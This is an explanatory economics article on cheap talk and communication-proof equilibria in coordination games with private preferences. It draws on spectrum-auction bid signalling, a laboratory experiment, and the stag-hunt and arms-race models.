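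The strong and mild messages in the earlier example worked because a strong claim risked a clash, which players with mild preferences wanted to avoid. If a coin flip settled every clash, this risk would disappear. A player who prefers L would then do better by saying "strong left" than "mild left", however mild her preference. She would get L instead of a coin flip against a mild opponent, and a coin flip instead of R against a strong one. Everyone would claim to feel strongly, and the four messages would convey no more than two. The mismatches made the claims believable, so players who can use communication to avoid a mismatch can no longer show how much they care.

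#### Why these equilibria do survive

Conversely, suppose a strategy has the three properties. It is an equilibrium because each type already sends a message that gives it the best available chance of its preferred action, and matching the partner's action is always a best reply. After the messages are sent, each player knows which action the other prefers. If they prefer the same action, both will get their best possible payoff. If they prefer different actions, they will play the one that one of them prefers, and any change would make that player worse off. No proposal is therefore acceptable to the types on both sides, so the strategy is strongly communication-proof.

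The two fallbacks and the coin flip, which are the rules used to trump other equilibria, all have the three properties and are themselves strongly communication-proof. Even the weak definition therefore rejects any equilibrium they trump.

### Different beliefs about types

None of the three properties involves how common each type is. Heller and Kuzmics conclude that communication-proof equilibria do not depend on the distribution of preferences, and that players can be wrong about the distribution, or about what others believe, without affecting the outcome.

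We can check this for the three main rules by asking what a player gains from saying "L" instead of "R" when her partner prefers L with probability q. The table shows how much saying "L" raises the chance that the players end up at L.

| Partner prefers L with probability | Fallback L | Coin flip | Fallback R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 points | 50 points | 10 points |
| 50% | 50 points | 50 points | 50 points |
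| 90% | 10 points | 50 points | 90 points |

The figures vary, but they are always positive. A player should say she prefers L if and only if she does, whatever she believes about the population. The same reasoning applies if players' types are correlated. For example, if someone who prefers L is especially likely to meet others who prefer R, she and her partner have different values of q in mind, but neither has a reason to change what she says.

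Equilibria that fail the test tend to be more sensitive to the distribution of types, so players would need to know quite a lot about one another to follow them. For example, following one's own taste without talking is no longer an equilibrium if 60 per cent of the population prefers L. Type 0.55 slightly prefers R, but she would get 0.27 by playing L and only 0.22 by playing R. In the example with strong and mild messages, the boundary is at 1/3 because type 1/3 is indifferent between the two messages when types are uniform, and it would move if the distribution changed.

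### Punishing the proposer

The definition of communication-proofness assumes that players judge a proposal by what it would give them. In an equilibrium, players could instead punish anyone who proposes a change, much as incumbents in the GOOD/BAD game could punish anyone who sends an unused message.

The population that uses strong and mild messages could keep out entrants who offer the coin-flip rule, even though its members would do better under that rule. Type 0.1 would go from 0.675 to 0.70, and type 0.4 from about 0.52 to 0.55. Suppose a few entrants replace the usual opening with a new message that offers the rule, and incumbents who hear it insist on the side they prefer. An entrant can tell which side that is from the incumbent's message, so her best response is to go along with it. She then gets L half the time and R half the time, for an average payoff of 1/2. Type 0.1 loses 0.175,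 type 0.4 loses about 0.02, and every other type loses something too, except a player who is exactly indifferent between the sides. While entrants are rare, they meet one another too seldom to make up these losses. The incumbents have no reason to respond differently, because insisting gets them their preferred action every time.

*Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* gives two replies to this objection, one for each way of reading the model. If the players are rational, they can word a proposal so that it avoids the punishment. For instance, an offer might take effect only if the other player makes it too, and otherwise leave the old arrangement in place. If behaviour evolves, the hostile response to a new message can drift, because nobody in the population sends that message.

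Both replies have some force, but they rely on assumptions that the formal definition does not include. Careful phrasing helps only if the listener takes the words at their usual meaning, as Farrell and Rabin assume in their account of cheap talk. Drift takes time, and the response can drift towards harsher punishment as well as away from it. The theorem is therefore most convincing for people who share a language, or for populations that have had a long time to settle.

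### The working paper and the published version

The article appeared in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2024. Its abstract gives the same definition of communication-proof equilibria, and the same three properties, as the July 2021 revision of the extended working paper. Both abstracts also state that these equilibria are robust to changes in players' beliefs and efficient at the interim stage.

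The 2021 abstract adds that communication-proof equilibria are "evolutionarily stable", but the published abstract of *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* omits this claim. It also describes these equilibria as a "small and relatively homogeneous subset" of all the equilibria, where the earlier abstract called them a narrow selection. The keywords still include "secret handshake" and "evolutionary robustness", so the link to Robson's argument remains.

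The shorter abstract is the safer summary because the working paper's stability result needs qualification. Fallback L and fallback R are neutrally stable, but they are evolutionarily stable only if there are exactly two messages, because unused messages create ties.

The coin flip can fail even the weaker test. Suppose that half the population has type 0.1 and half has type 0.6, and that everyone uses the coin-flip rule, for an average payoff of 0.625. A few entrants always add the digit 0 when they prefer L and 1 when they prefer R. This doesn't change their payoffs against incumbents, whose digits are random. But when two entrants disagree, their digits always differ, so they play L, which raises their average payoff against each other to 0.70. They can invade without using a new message or recognising one another. Entrants gain only on average over types, since those of type 0.6 get 0.50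 against other entrants instead of 0.55. The coin flip therefore passes the interim test in this population but is not neutrally stable when selection acts on average payoffs.

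## What the interim test costs and how it fits observed behaviour

The interim test rejects any handshake that makes even one type worse off, so a population may end up with a lower average payoff than it could have had.

### Average payoffs with uniform types

Suppose again that types are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

| How the population plays | Average payoff | Meetings that end in a mismatch |
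|---|---|---|
| Players follow their own taste without talking | 3/8 | 50% |
| Everyone plays R | 1/2 | None |
| Strong and mild messages, with clashes | 0.59 | 14% |
| Any communication-proof equilibrium | 5/8 | None |
| Somebody who knows both types picks the side with the larger total | 2/3 | None |

A player's preferred side is worth 3/4 on average and her other side 1/4. Players who follow their own taste match half the time, so they average 3/8. In a communication-proof equilibrium, half of all pairs prefer the same side, and both players get 3/4. In the other half, one player gets 3/4 and the other 1/4, whichever side they coordinate on. The average payoff is therefore 5/8 for every left tendency.

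Somebody who knew both types, u and v, would choose L when u + v is below 1 and R when it is above 1. The pair would then average

(1 + |u + v − 1|)/2.

With uniform types, u + v is 1/3 away from 1 on average, which gives 2/3. The gain over 5/8 comes from disagreements between players who care to different degrees.

Players cannot reach 2/3 by reporting their own types, because they would exaggerate. If everyone else is honest, an honest player of type 0.4 ends up at L 60 per cent of the time and expects a payoff of 0.52. If she claims to be type 0, she almost certainly ends up at L and expects 0.60. Every other player who prefers L also does best by claiming type 0, and every player who prefers R by claiming type 1. The reports then reveal only which side each player prefers. When two players disagree, their reports always add up to 1, so the total favours neither side and the average payoff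 returns to 5/8.

With uniform types, communication-proof play achieves three quarters of the possible gain over always playing R. Most of the remaining loss comes from the players' incentive to exaggerate, not from the interim test.

### When revealing intensity raises the average

In some populations, players can credibly reveal how much they care and earn more on average than in any communication-proof equilibrium. Suppose four types are equally common: 0.11, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.89. The first and last have strong preferences, and the middle two have mild ones. In a communication-proof equilibrium, players earn an average of 0.7 when they agree and 0.5 when they disagree, or 0.6 overall.

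Now suppose players say which side they prefer and whether they feel strongly, and each adds a random digit from 0 to 9. They follow these rules:

- If they prefer the same side, they play it.
- If they disagree and only one feels strongly, they play that player's side.
- If they disagree and both have mild preferences, they use the digits to toss a fair coin.
- If they disagree and both feel strongly, they add their digits and look at the last digit of the sum. They play L if it is 0, 1 or 2, and R if it is 3, 4 or 5. If it is 6 or more, they have no agreed rule.

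Without an agreed rule, each player in a clash insists on her own side with probability 0.89 and otherwise gives way. This is an equilibrium because it leaves the other player indifferent between the two. The players mismatch about four times in five, and each expects a payoff of only about 0.10. But clashes without a rule are rare, and only 4 per cent of all meetings end in a mismatch.

| | Coin-flip rule | Honest about strength | Misstates her strength |
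|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference | 0.695 | 0.752 | 0.598 |
| Mild preference | 0.505 | 0.5025 | 0.501 |
| **Average of all types** | **0.600** | **0.627** | |

The average rises to 0.627 because strong players get their way against mild ones, who lose very little by giving way. If someone who knew everyone's type always chose the side with the larger total, the average would be about 0.648.

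The occasional mismatch deters mild players from claiming to feel strongly. Suppose a player of type 0.49 makes that claim. When she meets a mild player who prefers R, she gets L for certain instead of facing a coin flip, which raises her payoff from 0.50 to 0.51. When she meets a strong player who prefers R, she risks a clash, and her payoff falls from 0.49 to about 0.474. The loss is slightly larger than the gain.

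If two strong players can talk again when they find they have no rule, they will toss a coin, because this raises each player's expected payoff from about 0.10 to 0.50. Mild players can then lie without risk, as in the earlier example with strong and mild messages, and a player of type 0.49 would get 0.50 instead of 0.49 by lying to a strong opponent. The population's average payoff therefore falls back to 0.6, a loss of 0.027 per meeting, even though two strong players who clash are better off tossing the coin.

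The example depends on fairly precise conditions. If strong players made up less than about 39 per cent of the population, with the two sides still equally common, mild players would lie despite the clashes. Revealing intensity can also do more harm than good. With uniform types, the strong and mild messages in the first table lead to mismatches in 14 per cent of meetings, and players would do better on average by flipping a coin.

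### Which improvements remain possible

The equilibrium that averages 0.627 makes mild types slightly worse off than the coin flip does. This is expected because *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* states that every communication-proof equilibrium is interim Pareto efficient, meaning that no alternative can help some types without hurting others.

To see why, suppose an alternative were at least as good for every type as a communication-proof equilibrium with left tendency t. Players who agree already get their best payoff, so any improvement has to come from disagreements. In those meetings, players who prefer L would need a chance of at least t of ending up at L, while players who prefer R would need that chance to be at most t. But each disagreement has one player from each side, so the average chance must be the same for both groups. Both conditions can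 therefore hold only if everybody's chance is exactly t, in which case nobody gains. Mismatches make the conditions harder to meet.

This argument does not assume that players have a reason to be honest about their types under the alternative. Even somebody who knew all the types could not make every type better off. With uniform types, choosing the option with the larger total payoff raises the average payoff from 5/8 to 2/3, but a player of type 0.4 gets 0.52 instead of the 0.55 she expects from a coin flip.

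Heller and Kuzmics also compare average payoffs before players know their types. They find that no equilibrium without mismatches has a higher average than the better of fallback L and fallback R. Let q be the share of players who prefer L, and let l be how much more they get from L than from R, on average. Let r be how much more the other players get from R than from L. A pair disagrees with probability 2q(1 − q). Settling a disagreement at L instead of R then raises one player's payoff by l on average and lowers the other's by r. With left tendency t, the average payoff in the population therefore exceeds that of fallback R by

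q(1 − q)(l − r)t.

This average is highest at t = 1 (fallback L) if l is larger than r, and at t = 0 (fallback R) if r is larger. The same formula caps the average in every other equilibrium without mismatches, since players who prefer the same side must all have the same chance of getting it, however strongly they feel. Such an equilibrium could differ from the communication-proof ones only if players sometimes coordinate on one action when both prefer the other, which lowers the average. An equilibrium can therefore beat both fallbacks only if it includes some mismatches, as in the four-type example.

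### Agreeing before types are known

Suppose players can also agree on a convention before they learn their types. At that stage they all share an interest in a high average payoff. If they could not talk again after sending their messages, the four-type population would choose to reveal intensity and get 0.627.

If they can talk again, they know they would remove any mismatch that arose, so a plan that depends on mismatches is not credible, and they can choose only among communication-proof equilibria. By the formula above, they choose fallback L if l exceeds r and fallback R if r exceeds l. In the earlier population with types 0.1 and 0.6, l is 0.8 and r is 0.2, so only fallback L survives.

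If l and r are exactly equal, as they are with uniform types and in the four-type example, the earlier stage gives players no reason to prefer one left tendency to another.

Unlike the interim test alone, the extra stage makes the outcome depend on what players believe. To choose the better fallback, players must know which side feels more strongly on average, though they don't need to know which side is larger. Two groups that disagree about which side feels more strongly could propose different fallbacks, each expecting its own to raise the average.

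### Stability with and without talk

Fallback R can survive small groups of entrants even when fallback L gives a higher average payoff. Suppose that incumbents in the population with types 0.1 and 0.6 use fallback R and treat any unfamiliar message as meaning "I prefer L". For entrants to use fallback L with each other, an entrant of type 0.1 has to recognise an entrant of type 0.6 who is willing to give way, so the entrant of type 0.6 must send an unfamiliar message. Incumbents then treat her as preferring L, and she ends up at L whenever she meets an incumbent who prefers it. Her average payoff against incumbents falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the entrants cannot make up this loss while they are rare.

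For this reason, fallback R is neutrally stable in Heller and Kuzmics's model, and so is fallback L if players take unfamiliar messages to mean "I prefer R". With exactly two messages, none are unfamiliar, and both fallbacks are evolutionarily stable.

However, nothing stops the incumbents' interpretation of unfamiliar messages from drifting. If they come to read some new message as "I prefer R", entrants of type 0.6 can use it to identify themselves without losing any payoff. Entrants of type 0.1 can use another new message that incumbents still read as "I prefer L", and the previously blocked handshake becomes possible.

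When players cannot talk, mismatches may persist indefinitely, as they did in the population where three quarters of people had extreme types. The same happens whenever the density of types is greater than 1 near both 0 and 1. The share x of players who choose L then moves away from both 0 and 1, so at least one point between them must be stable. At that point, a fraction 2x(1 − x) of meetings end in a mismatch.

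Mismatches are therefore most likely to last where many people on both sides have strong preferences and no way to announce them. Heller and Kuzmics's theorem predicts that if people can talk, they will announce which side they prefer, but not how strongly, and then always coordinate. Observed behaviour matches only part of this prediction.

### Signals in a spectrum auction

Firms that want to divide a market between them face a similar problem, and some tried to solve it during a US government auction. From August 1996 to January 1997, the Federal Communications Commission sold 1,479 wireless licences, three in each of 493 local markets. Firms bid on all the licences over many rounds and could see who had bid what after each round. The auction ended when a round passed without a new bid.

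*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how some firms put messages in the last three digits of their bids. The digits cost almost nothing, because bids were often in the hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. For example, USWest and McLeod were competing for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota (market 378). In round 59, USWest bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been the highest bidder since round 24 with $287,000. USWest used the last three digits to tell McLeod which market to leave. McLeod paid more to retake Waterloo and bid again for Rochester. USWest then bid $62,378 against McLeod in Marshalltown, Iowa, and won Rochester with a bid of $1,059,000, almost double the price in round 46.

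A sender uses this kind of message to indicate which licence it wants, as in a communication-proof equilibrium. But the sender can name any of 493 markets, so the message isn't binary. It also isn't pure cheap talk, because the bid that carried the digits raised McLeod's costs in Waterloo, and USWest would have had to buy that licence if McLeod had not bid again. A firm could therefore show how much it wanted a licence by continuing to punish its rival. Players in Heller and Kuzmics's equilibria cannot convey that kind of information.

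Coordination was far from perfect. Cramton and Schwartz searched 23,157 bids for attempts to warn off a rival and found 37 episodes. They counted an episode as successful if the firm that gave the warning won the disputed licence within five rounds of giving it.

| | Episodes | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings with a market number in the digits | 23 | 12 |
| Warnings without one | 14 | 7 |
| **Total** | **37** | **19** |

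Firms succeeded about half the time with or without the digits, so the punishment may have mattered more than the message. The true success rate could be higher or lower because, to avoid counting coincidences, Cramton and Schwartz left out some warnings that seemed to work at once and some isolated ones that failed. They also counted an attempt as a failure if a third firm later bid for the licence, which cannot happen in a two-player game.

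Only six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly, but they won about 40 per cent of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On the two groups of licences open to firms of any size, they paid $2.50 per person covered, compared with $4.34 for other bidders. But prices were not noticeably lower on the licences that firms won after a successful warning, though these may have been the most keenly contested. Cramton and Schwartz acknowledge that the evidence is circumstantial, because they inferred the firms' intentions from the bids.

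The auction shows that rivals can use nearly costless signals to divide a market. *Collusive Bidding* (2000), a companion article, also describes how bidders used targeted punishments to enforce such a division. Binary messages and the absence of mismatches do not fit the record well, but the auction had many more bidders, actions and possible agreements than the coordination game.

### A laboratory test with private intensities

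A laboratory experiment can come closer to the model, but few have studied coordination between people with private preferences. Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) write in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* that the evidence on coordination with incomplete information is limited and mostly concerns public information about something that affects everyone.

In their own experiment, two players earned something only if both chose X or both chose Y. One player always preferred X and the other always preferred Y, and both knew this. A player got 1 point, worth £1, for matching on her preferred action. For matching on the other action she got either 0.90 points, with a 40 per cent chance, or 0.65. Each player knew her own value but not the other player's. Players with a value of 0.65 had the stronger preference because they lost more by giving way.

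The experiment had 144 students, divided equally among three versions. In the first, nobody sent messages. In the second, one randomly chosen player in each pair sent a message, and in the third, both players did so simultaneously. A message announced either 0.65 or 0.90 and did not have to be true. Participants played 20 rounds and changed partners at random after each one.

| | No messages | One-way | Two-way |
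|---|---|---|---|
| Honest announcements | n/a | 81% | 78% |
| Pairs that matched | 52% | 69% | 63% |

Since the players always disagreed, Heller and Kuzmics's theory predicts that messages would reveal nothing about intensity and that everyone would match. Pairs could have matched by always playing X. With two-way messages, they could also have chosen X or Y with equal probability by announcing values at random and playing X if the announcements were the same and Y if they differed. Either rule would have given them 0.875 on average.

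Their behaviour was closer to an equilibrium that the interim test rejects, in which everyone is honest. If the values differ, the player with 0.90 gives way. If the values are the same, each player randomises between X and Y, and about half of these pairs mismatch. The next table shows how often pairs matched in the two-way version when both players had been honest.

| Players' values | Coin flip | Equilibrium that reveals intensity | Observed |
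|---|---|---|---|
| One 0.65, one 0.90 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Both 0.65 | 100% | 48% | 52% |
| Both 0.90 | 100% | 50% | 52% |

These mismatches greatly reduced players' payoffs. The equilibrium that reveals intensity has an average payoff of 0.67, while the recorded outcomes in the two-way version give an average of about 0.56 across all pairs, honest or not. Communication still helped, since players without messages averaged about 0.47.

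The result counts against the idea that people who can talk will naturally use messages only to say which action they prefer. But participants had no messages for stating a preferred action and already knew which action each of them preferred, so the experiment could not show whether people use talk to find an action they both like. It also had only one round of messages, so players who discovered that they had the same value could not then propose a coin flip, the step that removes mismatches in Heller and Kuzmics's argument. The honest pairs behaved as we would expect from their theory if a later handshake is impossible.

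The equilibrium that reveals intensity also depends on the distribution of types, which the experimenters chose carefully. A coin flip would work with any distribution, but with payoffs of 0.65 and 0.90, this equilibrium exists only if the chance of a 0.90 value is between about 33 and 40 per cent. Outside that range, some players would do better by lying.

The one-way results are harder to explain with either theory. A player who cares only about her own payoff should always announce 0.65 if the listener will respond by giving way. Yet senders with a value of 0.90 were honest 79 per cent of the time, which usually meant giving up their preferred action. Cabrales and colleagues suggest that people dislike lying. A mild dislike would be enough in this experiment, because a successful lie gained the sender only 10 pence. They also cite Blume, Lai and Lim, who found in 2023 that people become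 less averse to lying with experience.

Honest one-way messages led to more matches than two-way messages because only one player's announcement determined who should give way. The advantage grew in the later rounds, but the evidence for it is modest. Each version had six groups whose members played only with one another, and the difference in payoffs over all 20 rounds was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

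## When some types would misuse the handshake

In the coordination game with L and R, a player who persuades her partner to play L wants to play L too. In other games, a player may want others to honor a handshake that she doesn't honor herself. Imitators in the prisoner's dilemma give the handshake and then defect, and they spread because anyone gains by copying them. When preferences are private, perhaps only some types have a reason to cheat, in which case a handshake may survive despite them.

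### Hardliners in a stag hunt

Consider an invented stag hunt, which serves only as an illustration. Most people are ordinary types with these payoffs.

| | Other plays Stag | Other plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **You play Stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **You play Hare** | 3 | 2 |

A share q of the population are hardliners, who dislike hunting stag so much that they always play Hare. They also get 3 from Hare if the other player hunts stag and 2 if not. Nobody can see who is a hardliner.

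At first everyone plays Hare and gets 2. A few entrants then adopt a signal, and the ordinary types among them play Stag with anyone who gives it. Hardliners adopt the signal too, because they get 3 instead of 2 when their partner plays Stag. The signal distinguishes entrants from incumbents but not ordinary types from hardliners.

When an ordinary entrant meets another entrant, its average payoff is 4(1 − q) from Stag and 3(1 − q) + 2q = 3 − q from Hare. Stag is therefore the better reply only if q is below 1/3.

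| Share of hardliners | Stag pays | Hare pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

When q is 0.2, ordinary types get 3.2 from other entrants and hardliners get 2.8. Both figures are above 2, so the handshake passes the interim test even though a fifth of the people who use it never keep to it.

When q is 0.4, both types would still get more than 2 from the handshake, but it fails because it is not an equilibrium. An ordinary entrant does better by giving the signal and playing Hare, and once all ordinary entrants do so, everyone gets 2 again. Mutants who play Stag regardless could spread for a while, as handshakers do in the prisoner's dilemma, before ordinary types who play Hare displace them.

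Giving players more messages does not help when q is 0.4. Suppose both players send one of several messages at the same time. Hardliners make up 40 per cent of all senders, so they must make up at least 40 per cent of the senders of some message. Nobody will play Stag against a person who sends that message. But hardliners choose whichever message is most likely to get their partner to play Stag, so since some of them send this one, no other message can get a partner to play Stag either.

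### When every type wants the same response

In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) prove a related result for a security dilemma, in which each side may attack out of fear that the other will. In each period, an older member of one group meets a younger member of another. Each group is permanently either normal or bad, and members of bad groups always choose conflict. Normal players do best if both sides choose peace, but prefer conflict if they expect it from the other side. Only the older player can send a message.

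If sending a message doesn't lower the sender's payoff, the message conveys nothing. Suppose the younger player were more likely to choose peace after one message than after another. Every older player, normal or bad, would send the first message, because both types gain when the younger player chooses peace. The younger player would then learn nothing from it.

This result does not rule out the handshake that works when q is 0.2. In that case, the messages carry no information about types, before or after the change. They only show that the sender follows the new convention, which is enough when ordinary types are willing to risk playing with an entrant whose type they don't know.

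Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, show that the effect of cheap talk depends heavily on whether the types want the same response. Two firms decide whether to invest. Investing costs a firm 90 or 110 and brings in 100 only if both invest. Everyone knows that the second firm's cost is 90, while the first firm's cost is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 otherwise. A firm also gets x whenever the other invests. Without talk, the second firm would lose at least 10 on average by investing, so neither firm invests.

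If x is −1 and the first firm can speak, it tells the truth about its cost. A high-cost firm never invests and doesn't want the other to invest, so it has no reason to hide its cost. If x is 1, a high-cost firm gains when the other invests and would claim to have low costs, so the second firm ignores the claim and nobody invests. Raising x from −1 to 1 therefore prevents two low-cost firms from investing together, even though it makes joint investment more valuable to them.

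Baliga and Morris prove that a single speaker conveys nothing if the listener has only two possible actions and every type of speaker prefers the same one. With three actions, the speaker can convey some information even if all types rank the actions identically, because the types may disagree about gambles between them. Even with two actions, players can convey information if both speak.

In their example of this, each firm's cost is 10, 90 or 110, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and x is 1. Firms with a cost of 90 send one message, and all others send a second. If both firms send the first message, both invest. If both send the second, each invests only if its cost is 10. If the messages differ, neither invests.

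A firm with a cost of 110 wants the other firm to invest as often as possible. Its usual message gets the other firm to invest half the time, while the alternative message would do so only a third of the time. A firm with a cost of 90 loses heavily if it invests alone, so it accepts a lower chance that the other firm will invest in return for knowing when that will happen.

The example corrects a claim in an earlier draft by Baliga and Morris that two-way talk could not convey information in such games. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov make a similar claim in an appendix, but they say elsewhere in the paper that a reply from the listener can make free messages informative. Their result on one-way talk is more reliable than their claim about two-way talk.

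### Talk that stops an arms race

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, use two-way talk to overcome a more serious problem. Two countries decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons. Each country has its own cost of building, c, which only it knows. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it gains a small amount µ minus its cost, and its unarmed rival loses d. Countries with a cost below µ always build, and the rest prefer that neither builds.

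Even very rare always-armers can cause everyone to arm. Suppose costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, d is 2 and µ is 0.01, so 1 per cent of countries always arm. Some countries with slightly higher costs will arm because of that 1 per cent, which brings the total to 3 per cent. More countries arm in response to this larger risk, and the total rises to 7, 15, 31, 62 and finally 100 per cent. Without talk, universal arming is the only equilibrium. Baliga and Sjöström show that, however small µ is, this happens whenever the share of countries with costs below c is at least c/d for every c.

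A handshake that merely proposed peace would fail here, because the same chain of fear would run among the entrants. Messages have to change what players believe about each other's types. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, countries say "Hawk" or "Dove", and there are three groups:

- **Very tough** countries have the lowest costs. They say Dove and then build.
- **Fairly tough** countries have somewhat higher costs. They say Hawk, and build unless the other country says Hawk too.
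- **Normal** countries say Dove, and build only if the other says Hawk.

In the example with µ = 0.01, about 7 per cent of countries are very tough, 11 per cent fairly tough and 81 per cent normal. The table shows the average payoff for a country in each group under different plans. Without talk, each would get minus its cost.

| Cost of building | Say Hawk | Say Dove, then build | Say Dove, then build only if the other says Hawk |
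|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (very tough) | −0.004 | **0.003** | −0.144 |
| 0.12 (fairly tough) | **−0.106** | −0.112 | −0.157 |
| 0.50 (normal) | −0.443 | −0.492 | **−0.200** |

Very tough countries say Dove because it gives them the best chance of facing an unarmed rival. Fairly tough countries say Hawk because they then know what the rival will do. They arm if the rival says Dove, but can safely stay unarmed if it also says Hawk, since countries that always arm never say Hawk.

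When two countries have both said Dove, neither is one of the fairly tough types, through whom fear would have spread. Each normal country accepts a risk of about 8 per cent that the other is very tough. Peace becomes more common as the share of always-armers falls.

| Countries that always arm | Neither side arms | One side arms alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 88% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 96% | 2% |

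Always-armers therefore still exploit others. Baliga and Sjöström show that this happens in every equilibrium where peace is possible, because an always-armer that revealed itself would face an armed rival. They compare such countries to Hitler's Germany, which in 1935 signed an agreement limiting its fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's and later abandoned it. The comparison illustrates the strategy but does not test the model. The model also has a less favourable equilibrium of the same form, in which both sides stay unarmed only about half the time, even when always-armers are extremely rare.

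All types do better than under universal arming, so a group that introduced these messages would pass the interim test. The resulting equilibrium would not be communication-proof under Heller and Kuzmics's definition, though Baliga and Sjöström do not apply that definition to the example. Suppose one country has said Hawk and the other Dove, and they are about to arm. Only about 1.1 per cent of the countries that say Dove are always-armers, and a fairly tough country would accept that risk. If the two could talk again, they could agree not to arm. Everyone would gain, and only always-armers would break the agreement.

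But always-armers would then do better by saying Hawk, since almost nobody would arm against them. The messages would no longer separate the types, just as strong and mild messages stop separating them in the coordination game once players can get out of a clash by talking.

The models differ in several assumptions, which account for their different conclusions.

| | Who speaks | Who might break the agreement | What free messages achieve |
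|---|---|---|---|
| Invented stag hunt, q = 0.2 | Both | Hardliners, otherwise one ordinary type | Move play to Stag without revealing types |
| Invented stag hunt, q = 0.4 | Both | Hardliners, otherwise one ordinary type | Nothing |
| Gyarmathy and Lukyanov | One side | Bad groups | Reveal nothing |
| Baliga and Sjöström | Both | Rare always-armers, and many types who might arm out of fear | Reveal enough to make peace likely |

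Two-way talk alone is not enough, as the stag hunt with 40 per cent hardliners shows. Baliga and Sjöström's result also requires dangerous types to be rare, and it requires intermediate types who value certainty enough to announce that they are hawks.

### Farrell's test for new messages

Joseph Farrell's *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993) offers another way to decide which new messages should change behaviour. Farrell assumes that players share a language, so a listener understands an unexpected message and only has to decide whether to believe it. In such a message, called a neologism, the speaker claims to belong to a certain set of types. The neologism is credible if exactly those types would do better than in the current equilibrium if the listener believed it and responded in her own best interest. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no credible neologism exists.

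In the stag hunt, "I am an ordinary type" is not credible, because hardliners would also gain from saying it. "I could be either type, but let us hunt stag" covers both types. It is credible when q is 0.2, because both types gain if the listener plays Stag, but not when q is 0.4, because the listener's best response is then Hare and neither type gains. Here Farrell's test, extended to a game in which the speaker also acts, gives the same results as the requirement that no type lose.

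The two tests can disagree because Farrell's leaves out types who do not send the new message. Suppose a job applicant is equally likely to be experienced or a novice. An employer can offer a senior post, a standard post or a training place. She would offer the senior post to an applicant she knew was experienced, the training place to one she knew was a novice, and the standard post if she couldn't tell.

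| | Senior post | Standard post | Training place |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experienced applicant gets** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Novice gets** | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If applicants reveal nothing, everyone gets the standard post. "I am experienced" is then a credible neologism, because an experienced applicant would gain by being believed and a novice would lose. But if every experienced applicant said so, the employer would offer the others training places, and novices would claim experience to avoid them. Honest messages are therefore not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium outcome is that everyone gets the standard post, and the neologism upsets it, so this is one of the games that Farrell found have no neologism-proof equilibrium.

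The applicants' original equilibrium survives the interim test both because the proposed change would cut a novice's payoff from 2 to 0 and because it would not lead to another equilibrium. The interim test is therefore less demanding, and it does not reject an outcome when there is nothing stable to replace it.

A message can also pass Farrell's test even if it makes the listener worse off. In the game with L and R, suppose people use fallback R and one player gets the last word. She might say, "I prefer L and I am going to play it." If the listener believed her, exactly the types who prefer L would gain, and the listener would do best to play L. The message is therefore credible in Farrell's sense, but a listener who prefers R is worse off. Fallback R survives the interim test because that test protects the listener as well as the speaker.

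Experiments can help show which test describes people better. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, found that subjects played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof. Senders also departed from equilibrium in ways that the credibility of the neologism predicted, and receivers seemed to understand why. This supports Farrell's account of a single speaker facing a listener, but it does not show what two people would do if both had private preferences and either could reply.

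A reply can matter even when only one speaker is informed. Baliga and Sjöström's *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria* adapts Farrell's test to a listener who cannot cut off the conversation. After one message narrows down the possible types, another may separate those that remain, so messages that group several types together become harder to sustain.

### How far Heller and Kuzmics's result extends

The three properties of communication-proof equilibria depend on what players get when they fail to match. In the main model they get nothing. Heller and Kuzmics also consider two-action coordination games in which a mismatch can leave one player better off than the other. Any strategy with the three properties still survives further talk. But to show that nothing else survives, *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* has to assume that each type's favourite match is risk-dominant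 for that type. If some types resemble stag hunters, who prefer one match but find the other action safer, equilibria with mismatches can survive too.

In an invented example, half the population prefers to match on R and has the payoffs below. The other half prefers to match on L and has the same payoffs with L and R swapped.

| | Other plays L | Other plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **You play L** | 4 | 9 |
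| **You play R** | 0 | 10 |

Players first say which side they prefer. If they agree, they play that side and get 10 each. If they disagree, each plays the other's favourite with probability 4/5 and their own with probability 1/5. This is an equilibrium because each player then gets 8 on average from either action. Players who disagree mismatch 68 per cent of the time.

They still have no reason to renegotiate. A coin flip would give them 7 each, and always settling on one side would give one player 10 and the other 4. In the main model, a mismatch gives both players nothing, so they can always agree on something better. Here, a mismatch is usually a good compromise because each player is likely to be on the safe side of it.

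#### Types who always play one action

Heller and Kuzmics also add a few extreme types who always play L or always play R. A player who always plays L wants a partner who plays L, and gets one most often by truthfully signaling L. These types therefore have no reason to mislead anyone, unlike hardliners in the stag hunt.

These extreme types nevertheless remove most of the freedom in how an equilibrium settles disagreements. Its left tendency must equal the share of these types who favour L, whereas without them it could take any value that the available messages can produce.

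To see why, suppose that 3 per cent of people always play L and 1 per cent always play R. An ordinary player mismatches with one of these people when a disagreement between them is settled against that person. The table shows how often this happens for each thing she might say.

| Left tendency | Mismatches if she says "L" | Mismatches if she says "R" |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.50% | 1.50% |
| 3/4 | 0.75% | 0.75% |
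| 1 | 1.00% | None |

A player who hardly cares which side she takes wants mainly to avoid a mismatch. She would say "L" under a coin flip even if she slightly preferred R, and "R" under fallback L even if she slightly preferred L. The risk of a mismatch is the same for both messages only when the left tendency is 3/4, so only then can everyone truthfully state a preferred side.

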